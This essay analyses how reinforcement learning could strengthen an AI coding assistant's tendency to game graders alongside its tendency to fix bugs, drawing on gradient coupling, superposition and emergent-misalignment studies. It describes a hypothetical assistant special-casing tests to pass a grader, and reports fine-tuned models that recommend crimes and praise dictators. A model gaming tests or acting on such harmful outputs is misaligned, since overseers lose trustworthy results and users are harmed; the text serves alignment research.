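Suppose the weights affect the expected reward $J$ only through measures like these, and let $\beta_j = \partial J/\partial s_j$ be the sensitivity of reward to disposition $j$. By the chain rule, $\nabla J = \sum_j \beta_j \nabla s_j$. A small step $\Delta\theta = \eta\nabla J$ then changes disposition $i$ by about

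$$\Delta s_i = \eta \sum_j K_{ij}\,\beta_j, \qquad K_{ij} = \nabla s_i \cdot \nabla s_j$$

The inner product $K_{ij}$ is the coupling between the two dispositions. It is symmetric, so rewarding formatting moves bug-fixing as much as an equal reward for bug-fixing moves formatting. For these two measures, P4 amounts to $K_{GH} \le 0$. This version of P4 concerns measured dispositions, so researchers could test it whether or not H and G are separate drives.

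In the toy model, the coupling between $w_H$ and $w_G$ is zero by construction. On the task with the faulty date test, the coupling between helping and passing is negative, but only because the task has two possible answers.

A network with three weights shows where a positive coupling can come from. Let $r$ be how well the assistant reads the code, and let $u$ and $v$ be how strongly that reading feeds into formatting and bug-fixing, so that $s_G = ur$ and $s_H = vr$. Then $K_{GG} = r^2 + u^2$, $K_{HH} = r^2 + v^2$ and $K_{GH} = uv$. The coupling comes entirely from the shared weight $r$, because each of the other weights affects only one disposition. With $r^2 = 0.4$, $u^2 = v^2 = 0.6$ and all three weights positive,

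$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.6 \\ 0.6 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The table gives the effect of one small step under three different graders.

| What the grader does | $\beta_G$ | $\beta_H$ | Change in formatting | Change in bug-fixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards formatting | 1 | 0 | $+1\eta$ | $+0.6\eta$ |
| Rewards formatting, penalises bug-fixing | 1 | −0.5 | $+0.7\eta$ | $+0.1\eta$ |
| Moves formatting alone | 1.56 | −0.94 | $+1\eta$ | 0 |

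P4 fails in the top row because rewarding the behaviour typical of G also strengthens the behaviour typical of H. In the middle row, the grader might deduct points whenever the assistant edits code that no test covers. The assistant still becomes slightly more likely to fix bugs in that code, because the improvement in its reading outweighs the penalty.

To raise formatting alone, developers would have to penalise bug-fixing 60 percent as strongly as they reward formatting. This gets much harder as the coupling approaches 1. At 0.99, the reward's sensitivities to formatting and bug-fixing have to be about 50.3 and −49.7. With those values, if the true coupling was 0.98, formatting would rise by $1.5\eta$ and bug-fixing would fall by $0.5\eta$. At a coupling of exactly 1, no reward that depends on these two measures can change one without changing the other.

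The size of real networks supports P4 only for dispositions whose gradients are unrelated. Two random directions in a space of a billion dimensions are almost perpendicular, with a typical coupling of about 0.00003 of the largest possible, so rewarding one such disposition would hardly affect the other. This is reasonable to expect of, say, formatting Python and translating Finnish proverbs, but much less so of H and G, which both require the assistant to understand the code and predict what an edit will do. Overlapping feature directions can also couple dispositions that have no skill in common.

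### Which quantities change independently

Some combinations of the two dispositions are uncoupled even though the dispositions themselves are not. Adding and subtracting the two rows of the formula gives

$$\Delta(s_G + s_H) = 1.6\,\eta\,(\beta_G + \beta_H), \qquad \Delta(s_G - s_H) = 0.4\,\eta\,(\beta_G - \beta_H)$$

A grader that rewards formatting and bug-fixing equally changes only the sum of the two tendencies, while one that rewards formatting and penalises bug-fixing by the same amount changes only their difference. We might call the sum thoroughness and the difference a preference for work that gets scored.

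If being independently trainable made something a drive, the assistant's drives would be thoroughness and the preference for scored work, neither of which is H or G. Rewarding formatting alone raises thoroughness by $1.6\eta$ but the preference by only $0.4\eta$, and at a coupling of 0.99 the ratio is 199 to 1. Someone who worries about training-gaming presumably cares mostly about the preference, which could change very little even when $s_G$ increases a lot.

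The coupling matrix doesn't identify thoroughness and this preference as the assistant's real drives either, because infinitely many other pairs are also uncoupled. One such pair is $s_G$ and $s_H - 0.6\,s_G$, since $0.6 - 0.6 \times 1 = 0$. The matrix can show that H and G, as measured, don't change independently. To choose among the uncoupled pairs, we would need another criterion, such as which quantities correspond to states inside the network.

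### The same formula in biology

Biologists use an equation of this form to predict how correlated traits evolve. Suppose pollinators favour tall plants, and tall plants tend to carry genes for a strong scent. Scent will then become stronger over the generations even if no pollinator responds to it. Lande's equation predicts the change in the average of each trait over one generation:

$$\Delta \bar z = G\beta$$

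Here $G$ is a matrix, unrelated to the drive G. Its diagonal entries are the additive genetic variances of the traits, roughly the variation that offspring inherit from their parents, and its other entries are the genetic covariances between traits. The vector $\beta$ contains the selection gradients. *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits* defines the selection gradient for a single trait as the derivative of log mean fitness with respect to the trait's mean.

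*Floral signals evolve in a predictable way under artificial and pollinator selection* divides each trait's response into a direct part, $G_{ii}\beta_i$, and an indirect part, the sum of $G_{ij}\beta_j$ over all other traits. In the middle row of the table, bug-fixing likewise changed by $-0.5\eta$ directly and $+0.6\eta$ indirectly. A researcher who measured only bug-fixing would have predicted a fall, even though it rose. According to *Selection and the direction of phenotypic evolution*, traits in natural populations also often fail to evolve as predicted, or evolve the opposite way, because they are correlated with traits that nobody measured.

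*A Multivariate Analysis of Genetic Constraints to Life History Evolution*, a study of wild red deer, explains that $G$ scales the response to selection and deflects it from the direction in which fitness rises fastest. The coupling matrix likewise deflects the response to reward. When the grader rewards only formatting, the combined change in the two dispositions is 31 degrees away from a change in formatting alone.

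The resemblance has a mathematical basis. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, starts from a population of variants, each with a trait value $\theta_i$ and a relative fitness $w_i$ that averages 1. The Price equation, which is true by definition, splits the change in the average trait into two parts:

$$\Delta\bar\theta = \mathrm{Cov}(w, \theta) + \mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta\theta)$$

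The covariance is the change caused by fitter variants becoming more common, and the other term is the change in the variants themselves. With several traits, regressing fitness linearly on them turns the covariance into $Mf$, where $M$ is the traits' covariance matrix and $f$ is the list of regression slopes. Frank notes that biologists often call this Lande's equation. As the population narrows to a single point, the slopes become gradients, and ordinary gradient descent has the same form with $M = \eta I$.

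Frank doesn't connect this to the coupling matrix, but the connection takes only a short argument. In an imagined population of networks around the real one, where every weight varies independently with a small variance $\eta$, the covariance between $s_i$ and $s_j$ is approximately $\eta K_{ij}$. So $\eta K$ is approximately Lande's matrix for this population. Grimmer similarly identifies the learning rate with the variance of a population.

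But developers train only one network, so there is no cloud of variants. Grimmer considers a lineage that starts from a single individual. The next generation has the same average genotype as the founder, because there was no variation for selection to act on. Mutation then adds a variance of $\mu^2$ in each generation, and selection begins to have an effect. Gradient descent, by contrast, changes a single network on the first step.

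Frank points out that in biology, strong selection reduces variation as the better variants take over, which slows further change until mutation restores variation. Training has no stock of variants to use up, and the coupling matrix changes only because the weights change.

Lande's equation relates traits that need not be rivals, such as a plant's height and its scent. The corresponding formula for training doesn't make H and G rivals either, since whether they rise together or one rises as the other falls depends on the values in the formula. The shared formula is useful for calculating side effects, but, as Grimmer objects, Frank's scheme classifies algorithms without identifying what evolutionary process, if any, would carry them out.

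### Steps, optimisers and a matrix that moves

The coupling formula is an approximation for small steps of plain gradient descent. In the three-weight network, when only formatting is rewarded, the formula gives an increase in $s_G$ of 1 for a large step with $\eta = 1$, but the actual increase is 1.49. The formula is off because the step increases both $u$ and $r$, and the disposition depends on their product.

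Few developers train large models with plain gradient descent. Adam rescales the step for each weight, so the coupling becomes $\nabla s_i^{\top} M\, \nabla s_j$, where the diagonal of $M$ holds each weight's scale. If an optimiser moved the shared weight $r$ only a quarter as far, the coupling in our example would fall from 0.6 to 0.15, and the response of formatting to its own reward would fall from 1 to 0.55, even with the same network and grader. Adam's momentum also keeps the weights moving when the current gradient is zero, so a disposition could keep changing for a while after reward had stopped depending on it.

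The matrix also changes during training, and this can reverse a result. With the grader that rewards formatting and penalises bug-fixing by half as much, if sensitivities stay fixed and training continues in very small steps, the log-odds of bug-fixing rise from 0.49 to about 0.55, then eventually fall well below where they began. The growth of the shared weight $r$ has the larger effect at first, but each step also shrinks $v$, the weight that only bug-fixing uses, and in time this matters more. So the middle row of the table correctly describes the first step but would be a poor forecast of the whole run. Gradients that researchers compute for a language model at the start of fine-tuning may also fail to predict the result of the whole run.

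Two networks can behave identically but have different couplings. If we double $u$ and $v$ and halve $r$, both dispositions stay the same, but the coupling rises from 0.6 to 0.96 of its largest possible size. Testing the assistant's behavior would not reveal this change, which would show up only when someone trained the assistant further.

In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) produced something similar in language models of 9 and 20 billion parameters. They use "coupling" more loosely, for any case where fine-tuning a model on one behaviour brings out another. They first trained the models on ordinary web text mixed with 1,000 documents about an invented character with two unrelated habits. One such character, Ducky, explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages people from having human friends. Afterwards, the models showed almost none of either behaviour.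 The team then fine-tuned them on 1,000 questions and answers showing only one of the behaviours, such as the rubber-duck explanations.

Both models also showed the other habit, which the fine-tuning had left out, in 23 to 93 percent of responses to relevant questions across three characters. Without the documents, the same fine-tuning never produced it. The effect was fairly specific. When the team fine-tuned the 9-billion-parameter model on a similar behaviour that the documents had not described, such as an interest in chemistry instead of quantum mechanics, the untrained habit appeared in at most 10 percent of responses, compared with 49 to 93 percent after fine-tuning on the behaviour the documents did describe.

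Hahm and colleagues then added documents about a second character, who had one of the first character's habits and one new habit. For Ducky, these documents linked discouraging friendships with recommending whisky. No document mentioned both rubber ducks and whisky, yet after fine-tuning on rubber-duck explanations, the model recommended whisky in 64 percent of responses. For the other two characters, the figures were 71 and 100 percent. The coupling formula doesn't guarantee this transfer. If each habit responds to its own reward at a rate of 1, and both documented pairs of habits have a coupling of 0.6, the remaining pair can have any coupling from −0.28 to 1.

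These experiments followed behaviour over entire fine-tuning runs and did not measure gradients, so they don't give values for $K$. The team also scored only 100 responses per behaviour. A behaviour with a 1 percent chance of appearing in each response would be missing from 100 independent responses about a third of the time, so the documents may have made the habits slightly more likely without anyone noticing. Still, the results are good evidence that whether P4 holds for two behaviours depends on the text a model was trained on, and that developers can't check it from current behaviour alone.

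### Two strategies that share a layer

A coupling is a single number that sums contributions from every weight. Two mechanisms could help each other in one part of a network and interfere in another. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) examined a network small enough for both effects to be seen.

The network was a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, but it had only two layers. Each layer had eight attention heads, which copy information from one position in the input to another. The input consisted of two pictures of handwritten characters, each followed by its label, and then a third picture that the network had to label. One of the first two pictures always belonged to the same class as the third. There were 12,800 classes of character with 20 pictures each, and every class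 kept the same label throughout training.

The network could succeed by in-context learning, which means finding the matching picture in the input and copying its label. It could also succeed by memorizing which label belongs to each class. Singh and colleagues found that the network eventually used its memory of the labels, but only to choose between the two labels in the input, and it almost always failed if the right one wasn't there. They call this context-constrained in-weights learning. I will call it the memory strategy.

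To tell the strategies apart, the team swapped the labels of the two pictures in the input. A network that copies from the matching picture gives the swapped label, and one that uses the memory strategy gives the label from training. The network mostly copied early in training. Both strategies were present between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, as the network shifted steadily from copying to the memory strategy.

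Each strategy uses both layers. When the network copies from a matching picture, first-layer heads pass information about each picture to the label after it. Second-layer heads then find the label with information about the matching picture and copy that label to the output. Under the memory strategy, first-layer heads attend to the label itself instead of the picture before it, but second-layer heads still find a label and copy it.

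The team confirmed this by swapping weights between checkpoints. When they put the final second layer into earlier checkpoints, each behaved much as it had before, except those from the very start of training. When they froze the first layer partway through training, the network's behaviour stopped changing. The takeover therefore happened in the first layer, while the second stayed almost the same.

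Surprisingly, copying from context was easier to learn when there was a competing memory strategy, because the two shared the second layer. The team trained a new network on data where labels changed from one input to the next, so that only copying could work, and it made very little progress. When they gave it a finished second layer from a network that had ended up using the memory strategy, it learned to copy quickly.

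That second layer might have been useful only because its network had once copied from context itself. To rule this out, the team trained another network on data that only the memory strategy could solve, and took second layers from various points in its training. Layers taken between 9.8 million and 31.5 million sequences allowed a new network to learn copying, while earlier and later ones did not. Once the memory strategy was fully formed, switching to data that allowed both strategies never brought copying back.

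The team reproduced this pattern, which they call coopetition, by applying gradient descent to four lists of numbers with the loss

$$\big(\|a^*\!\otimes b^*\!\otimes c^* - a\otimes b\otimes c\|^2 + \mu\big)\,\|d^*\!\otimes b^*\!\otimes c^* - d\otimes b\otimes c\|^2 + \alpha\,\|a\otimes d\|^2$$

The symbol $\otimes$ stands for multiplying every entry of one list by every entry of the next, and the stars mark the correct values. Copying needs $a$, $b$ and $c$, while the memory strategy needs $d$, $b$ and $c$, so $b$ and $c$ represent the shared second layer. The last term penalises having both $a$ and $d$, and the constant $\mu$ prevents copying alone from removing all the loss. The team made $d$ eight times as long as $a$, which slows its learning. In their simulations, $a$ came close to its correct value and then returned to zero as $d$ caught up.

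With $\mu = 0$, the faster strategy won permanently. This suggested that copying would last in a real network if it were as accurate as the memory strategy. When the team made copying easier by using the exact same picture in the context and the question, the network kept copying. A 12-layer transformer trained this way also showed no sign of losing the strategy. Someone who had watched the original run only up to its early peak would have expected copying to win there too.

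### Did copying shrink, or did it turn into memory?

Copying shrank as a disposition, since tests that measure it separately show its accuracy falling as the memory strategy improved. Its machinery changed in the first layer, where the heads took on a new job, while the second layer did the same job throughout. In the first layer, most of a label's attention goes either to itself or to the picture before it, so more of one generally means less of the other. A training step that helps the memory strategy in that layer will therefore tend to hurt copying, whereas early in training a step that improves the second layer can help both. Singh and colleagues did not calculate couplings, but a total coupling near zero could hide large contributions of opposite sign from the two layers.

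The memory strategy is distinct from copying and can develop without it. It still developed when the team disabled copying by stopping first-layer heads from attending to the previous position, and a transformer with only one layer can learn it too. The network in the main experiment converted parts it already had, but it could have reached the same strategy without them.

The second layer copies whichever label the first layer leads it to, much as the shared planner, the imagined assistant described earlier, searches for actions that reach whatever target another part of the network supplies. If reinforcement learning changed that target from "the program works" to "the tests pass", behavioural tests would show G growing and H shrinking. But most of the machinery that had served H would now serve G, so earlier training that improved the assistant's ability to help would also have made it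 better at gaming the grader.

The comparison with drives is limited, because copying and memory are two ways of reaching the same outcome, the correct label, while a drive is a tendency towards a particular outcome. The experiment is evidence about how mechanisms share parts in a very small network. It still undermines P4's assumption that what strengthens one mechanism can't also build up its rival, since the same training strengthened both mechanisms, at different times and in different layers.

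## Superposition and the strengthening of nearby features

When a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition, some feature directions must overlap. This overlap can couple dispositions even if they share no skill, so P1 could be true while P4 is false.

### Why features overlap

A layer whose activations are a list of $m$ numbers has room for only $m$ directions at right angles to one another, but a language model can use far more properties of text than that. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied what a network does about this. They gave small networks a list $x$ of feature values, made them compress it into a shorter list $h = Wx$, and trained them to recover the original as

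$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}Wx + b)$$

The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero. Column $w_i$ of $W$ is the direction that represents feature $i$. Each feature was zero with some fixed probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1.

With five features and two dimensions, the network represented more features when they were zero more often. When the features were almost always active, it represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each was zero 80 percent of the time, it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

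Before the bias and the ReLU, the network's reading of feature $i$ is

$$\|w_i\|^2 x_i + \sum_{j\neq i} \langle w_i, w_j\rangle\, x_j$$

The sum is interference, the part of the reading that comes from other features. Keeping an extra feature lowers the loss because the network can recover it, but raises the loss through interference. When only one feature is active, most of this added loss disappears, because the ReLU removes negative interference and a negative bias $b$ pushes small positive interference below zero, where the ReLU removes it too. Errors mostly arise when several features are active together, which is rare if each is usually zero. Wide layers can also hold many more features with little interference, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

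Elhage and colleagues suggest that real networks may noisily simulate much larger ones in which every feature has its own neuron. If so, H and G could be separate in the imagined larger network but overlap in the actual one, which is the only one training changes.

### Five features in a plane

In a regular pentagon, each direction is 72 degrees from its two neighbours (cosine about 0.31) and 144 degrees from the other two (cosine about −0.81). The table shows how the five readings change, before any bias or ReLU, when the activations move a distance of 1.

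| Feature | Angle from feature 1 | Push along feature 1 | Push at right angles to feature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | +1 | 0 |
| 2 | 72° | +0.31 | +0.95 |
| 3 | 144° | −0.81 | +0.59 |
| 4 | 216° | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| 5 | 288° | +0.31 | −0.95 |

A push along feature 1 strengthens two of the other four features and weakens the remaining two. No push can change only one reading, because two numbers describe any push in a plane and determine how much all five readings change.

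A different arrangement wouldn't help much. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), states that the squared overlaps of $d$ directions of length 1 in $m$ dimensions must add up to at least $d(d-m)/m$. For five directions in a plane the minimum is 7.5, which the pentagon achieves. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) proves that any arrangement spread this evenly gives each feature $m/d$ of a dimension, which is two fifths here.

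A negative bias can hide some of these side effects. If the bias suppresses readings below 0.35, a push of 1 along feature 1 shows up only in feature 1, but a push of 2 moves the neighbours by 0.62, which exceeds the cut-off. The bias also doesn't protect a neighbour that is already active, because its reading is above the cut-off and any push changes it.

### From a push to a prediction

*Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2026) uses this effect to explain emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on narrow flawed data, such as insecure code, makes it behave harmfully in unrelated conversations. On this account, features for insecure code lie close to features for harmful text, so strengthening the first also strengthens the second.

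The derivation is short. Let $d_j$ be the direction of feature $j$, and read the feature as $\langle h, d_j\rangle$. The quickest way to raise a target feature is to move $h$ along the target's own direction, so suppose that fine-tuning changes $h$ to $h + \alpha d_{\text{target}}$. The reading of feature $j$ then changes by

$$\langle h + \alpha d_{\text{target}}, d_j\rangle - \langle h, d_j\rangle = \alpha\,\langle d_j, d_{\text{target}}\rangle$$

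When the directions have length 1, feature $j$ increases by a fifth as much as the target if their cosine is 0.2, and decreases by that amount if it is −0.2.

But a gradient step moves weights, and $\alpha$ depends on how those weights meet a new input. Take a single layer with $h = Wx$. A step that raises the target feature on a training input $x$ changes $W$ by $\eta\, d_{\text{target}}x^{\top}$. On another input $x'$, feature $j$ then changes by

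$$\eta\,\langle x, x'\rangle\,\langle d_j, d_{\text{target}}\rangle$$

Here $\alpha = \eta\langle x, x'\rangle$, so the inputs have to overlap as well as the features. If a question about boredom and a request for code had orthogonal inputs at this layer, training on the code request would not change any feature of the answer to the question, however much the feature directions overlapped.

The formula also assumes that the network reads each feature along the same direction it writes it. Shi and colleagues distinguish the two directions. If a later layer reads feature $j$ along $v_j$, the side effect is $\alpha\langle v_j, d_{\text{target}}\rangle$. Suppose the network writes the target along $(1, 0)$ and feature $j$ along $(0.2, 0.98)$. Reading along $(0, 1.02)$ recovers feature $j$ at full strength and picks up nothing from the target, even though the two features' writing directions have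 a cosine of 0.2. The network can read every feature without interference only if their writing directions are linearly independent, which is impossible when features outnumber dimensions. But for any particular pair, a positive cosine is weaker evidence of a side effect than the derivation suggests.

### Insecure code and toxic text

Minegishi and colleagues tested the account on five models: Gemma-2 with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, Llama-3.1 8B and gpt-oss 20B. They fine-tuned the models on insecure or secure code, and separately on incorrect or correct advice about health, careers and the law. One example of the insecure code lets every user of a computer read and change a file. They then asked the models eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck. GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 100, and they counted an answer as misaligned if it was reasonably coherent but scored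 30 or less for alignment.

They used existing sparse autoencoders to find the relevant features. They showed each model a piece of code followed by a request to classify it as insecure or secure, and selected the 100 latents whose activity correlated best with the insecure label. They chose 100 for secure code in the same way, and another 100 that distinguished very toxic text from harmless text. They measured the closeness of two groups as the mean of the highest cosines between their directions.

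In Gemma-2 2B, this similarity to the toxic features was 0.209 for insecure code and 0.047 for secure code. Insecure code was closer than secure code to the toxic features in all five models, and in Gemma-2 2B the three kinds of incorrect advice were closer than their correct counterparts. During fine-tuning on insecure code, the activations moved quickly towards the insecure-code features and towards the toxic features, but not towards the secure-code features. The number of misaligned answers rose over the same period.

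They also tried to use the geometry to prevent the problem. They started with a mixture of secure and insecure code, removed the half of the examples whose activations were closest in direction to the toxic features, and fine-tuned on the rest.

| Training data | Misaligned answers, Gemma-2 2B | Perplexity on insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| Full mixture | 87 | 1.705 |
| Random half removed | 84 | 1.766 |
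| Examples removed by a language model judge | 59 | 1.820 |
| Half nearest to toxic features removed | 57 | 1.760 |

Removing the nearest half cut misaligned answers by 34.5 percent. In the 9-billion-parameter model, the count fell from 62 to 27, while random removal reduced it to 53.

The filter seems to have picked out an especially harmful part of the data, and perplexity gives some evidence that it didn't just remove the insecure code. If it had, the filtered model should have predicted insecure code worse than a model trained on a random half of the data. Instead, its perplexity was slightly lower, which means it predicted the code slightly better. The filter's lead over the language model judge is only two answers, which could easily be chance.

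### How well the geometry predicts misalignment

If closeness to toxic features causes misalignment, models with a higher similarity should produce more misaligned answers after training on insecure code. The three Gemma models follow this pattern, but three models would fall into the predicted order by chance one time in six, and the pattern does not hold when the other two models are included. Llama-3.1 8B has the highest similarity of the five, 0.303, but gave only 35 misaligned answers, while gpt-oss 20B has a similarity of 0.168 and gave 81. Across all five models, the correlation between similarity and the number of misaligned answers is about 0.03.

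This undercuts the statement by Minegishi and colleagues that models whose insecure-code features lie closer to toxic ones are more prone to emergent misalignment. It doesn't refute the account, because the autoencoders for the three families differ in size and design, so their cosines may not be comparable. Models also differ in how much a given push changes what they write.

Closeness also doesn't explain many of the misaligned answers. Gemma-2 2B gave 56 misaligned answers after training on secure code, whose features are hardly closer to the toxic ones than random directions are. It gave 57 after training on the filtered mixture, so the filter may have removed nearly all the harm that the insecure examples added.

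However, the filtering result can't show that the harm spread through overlap between features. The filter selects examples by how toxic their activations already look. Those examples might do the most damage because they contain malicious content, which the model would learn even if every feature had its own dimension. Minegishi and colleagues call their evidence primarily correlational and say that a causal test would involve changing how close the features are and measuring whether misalignment changes too.

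### Crowding or related meaning

Two features can overlap because the network has too few dimensions to keep all its features separate, or because the two are related. If a feature for insecure code overlaps one for insults only because dimensions are scarce, the spread of harm is an engineering flaw that a wider network would reduce. If they overlap because both involve disregard for other people, strengthening both is a generalisation with some justification.

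A simple estimate suggests that features overlap little by accident. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, expect typical overlaps to shrink as $\sqrt{1/m}$ when a network packs many features into $m$ dimensions. The activations of Gemma-2 2B have 2,304 dimensions, so a typical cosine would be about 0.02, and the highest of 100 random cosines would be about 0.05. The secure-code figure of 0.047 is close to that maximum, but the insecure-code figure of 0.209 is four times as high. Random crowding therefore can't explain why insecure code is so close to toxic text.

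Related meaning can probably bring features closer together. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained a network like the one in *Toy Models of Superposition* to compress lists of which common words appear in passages of Wikipedia. Words that tend to occur together ended up in similar directions. "December" lay near "Christmas", so a passage containing "December" raised the network's reading for "Christmas", which was usually correct. The paper calls this constructive interference. It produced clusters of related words and put the months in a circle, patterns other researchers have seen in language models. The clusters were clearest when the network had few dimensions, or when training penalised large weights.

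In slightly different earlier results, Elhage and colleagues found that their networks tended to place correlated features at right angles, and put them side by side only when there wasn't enough room. Prieto and colleagues attribute the difference to their own data, in which a few broad patterns account for much of the variation among thousands of words, so a network can save space by storing those patterns. Both results imply that overlap due to meaning can also weaken as a network gets wider, so width alone won't separate the two kinds of overlap.

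Minegishi and colleagues suggest that the relevant concepts are close because they occur together in pretraining text. If so, their result mostly reflects what the model has learned to associate, and "interference" is a poor name for it, because the association may be accurate. People who knowingly give others dangerous code are often malicious in other ways.

An even simpler possible explanation for the measurement is that some latents appear on both the insecure-code list and the toxic list. A shared latent has a cosine of 1 with itself. If 17 of the 100 insecure-code latents were shared, and the other 83 were no closer to the toxic list than secure code is, the average would be $(17 + 83 \times 0.047)/100$, or 0.209. The prompt makes some sharing plausible, since a model about to classify code as insecure may represent a general judgement that something is bad. Training would then be strengthening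 a single feature with two uses, with no spread to a neighbouring feature. Leask and colleagues found that different dictionaries can split the same activations differently. One autoencoder might therefore show two close features where another showed a shared one, for malice or for a kind of character.

### Features that rarely occur together

Sparsity makes interference rare when a network reads its features, but it may not protect them during training. Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, in which two features share one dimension in opposite directions, so that $h = f_1 - f_2$. Each feature is 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0. The network reads positive values of $h$ as feature 1 and negative values as feature 2, and makes an error only when both are active. If $p$ is 0.01, that happens once in 10,000 inputs.

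Suppose fine-tuning strengthens feature 1 by adding 0.3 to $h$ on every input. Whenever feature 2 is active alone, $h$ is −0.7 instead of −1, so feature 2 registers at 70 percent of its proper strength, even though the two features almost never occur together. If fine-tuning instead strengthened feature 1 only on inputs where it was already active, feature 2 would be unaffected on all but one input in 10,000. Sparsity protects features from a change that depends on the context, but not from one that applies to every input. Emergent misalignment looks more like a change that applies to every input, because models trained on code give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code.

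Interference between weights also depends on context. For *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, researchers at Anthropic trained a one-layer language model and calculated the direct effect of each component on every other, which they call a virtual weight. The largest virtual weight from the token "IN" to an output favoured "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text, so this weight could only make predictions worse. Such weights can arise because tokens and outputs share 256 dimensions, so the network can't set each connection separately. Olah, Nicholas Turner and Conerly (2025) had already studied weights of this kind in an artificial setting in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*.

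Most virtual weights made almost no difference. Removing the least effective 70 percent raised the loss, a measure of prediction error, by only 0.01 nats, and removing 85 percent raised it by 0.1. Some of the more effective weights were harmful, but the most effective were overwhelmingly helpful. These results suggest that interference is mostly harmless, although the team measured effectiveness on the original training text. A large weight between components that are never active together in that text could start to matter if fine-tuning or an unusual prompt activated both.

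### Whether a drive is a feature

Everything so far concerns features, and H and G may not be features. A network can represent test suites without having a drive to pass them. Elhage and colleagues considered defining a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. A drive could conceivably meet this definition, but we would have to examine such a network to find out.

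Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels of claim about a feature. The lowest is that some procedure can extract information about the feature from the activations. Higher levels require that changing the feature changes behaviour through the expected route, and the highest requires that an account in terms of features correctly predicts new cases, both inside the network and in its output. The claim that G produced an answer is near the top of this scale, so it needs stronger evidence than a cosine between two latents, which supports only claims near the bottom.

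A network also needs more width to compute outputs than to store them. For one family of logical tasks that Shi and colleagues review, the width needed to store $n$ outputs grows only as $\log n$, but the width needed to compute them grows at least roughly as $\sqrt{n}$. If drives are computations, estimates of how many features fit into a layer will overstate how many drives could fit there without sharing parts.

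The one-layer model shows that even a single choice can be hard to assign to one part of a computation. It correctly completes "ACETYLCHOLIN" with "E". Three paths through the network contribute to this prediction, but one ranks "Mrs" first, another "ely" and another "ATION". The model predicts "E" because all three score it fairly high. A finer division of the network might attribute the prediction more neatly, but at this level P2 would have no single source of the behaviour to strengthen.

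Whether the formula for a push extends to drives depends on how a drive combines its features. If G were a weighted sum of features, it would correspond to a direction, and the formula would apply directly. But suppose the coding assistant special-cases a test only when it represents both that a grader exists and that the test contradicts the request, and the strength of G is the product of the two activations. When both activations are 0.5, the strength is 0.25. A push that raises both by 0.1 increases the strength to 0.36, but a push that raises the first by 0.1 and lowers the second by 0.1 barely changes it, to 0.24. If the second activation stays at 0, strengthening the first has no effect. Predicting how a push changes G would therefore require knowing how G is computed from its features, as well as the angles between them.

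## Emergent misalignment and dispositions that shift together

The best evidence that training one disposition can change many others comes from experiments on emergent misalignment. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025, when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes in answer to questions unrelated to programming. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers in 20 percent of samples on eight questions they had selected, but in only 6 percent on 48 questions they had registered in advance.

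Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on nearly identical code, but with requests that presented it as material for a security course. Most of the broad misalignment disappeared, so learning to write the code can't be enough to cause the effect.

### Bad advice in many domains

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tested whether the effect was limited to code. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions in each of eight other domains, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. For each question, GPT-4o also wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. The team fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on each kind of answer, then asked the copies 44 unrelated questions. A grader model counted an answer as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal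 or unethical acts.

Training on any of the sets of wrong answers produced broad misalignment, while training on correct answers did not. When a user needed money quickly, a model trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong ones. The effect was about as strong in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, so the loss of safety training can't fully explain it.

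The competition argument is mostly about reinforcement learning, so another of the team's experiments, which used this method, is more relevant to it. They trained copies of o3-mini, a model that reasons in writing before it answers. A grader rewarded some copies for inaccurate answers in one of four domains and, for comparison, rewarded others for accurate answers. Rewarding inaccuracy caused significant misalignment in many of the domains, and caused more in a version of o3-mini without safety training. In supervised fine-tuning, a model might pick up a bad character from thousands of pages of deliberately incorrect text written by another model. In the reinforcement learning experiment, misalignment appeared even though the grader supplied only a score for each answer.

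### Ten latents out of 2.1 million

Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents on activations from GPT-4o's middle layer to see what fine-tuning had changed inside the model. They ran the original model and the misaligned ones on the 44 questions and kept the 1,000 latents whose average activity had risen the most. Then they steered the original model with each latent by adding a multiple of its direction to the activations while the model wrote. They kept the ten that produced the most misalignment with no more than 10 percent of answers incoherent.

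The strongest of the ten latents, which the team called the "toxic persona" latent, is most active in ordinary text on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models reduced their misalignment. Among the models in this comparison, the rise in this latent's activation alone separated every misaligned model from every aligned one. Many of the other nine latents respond to some form of sarcasm.

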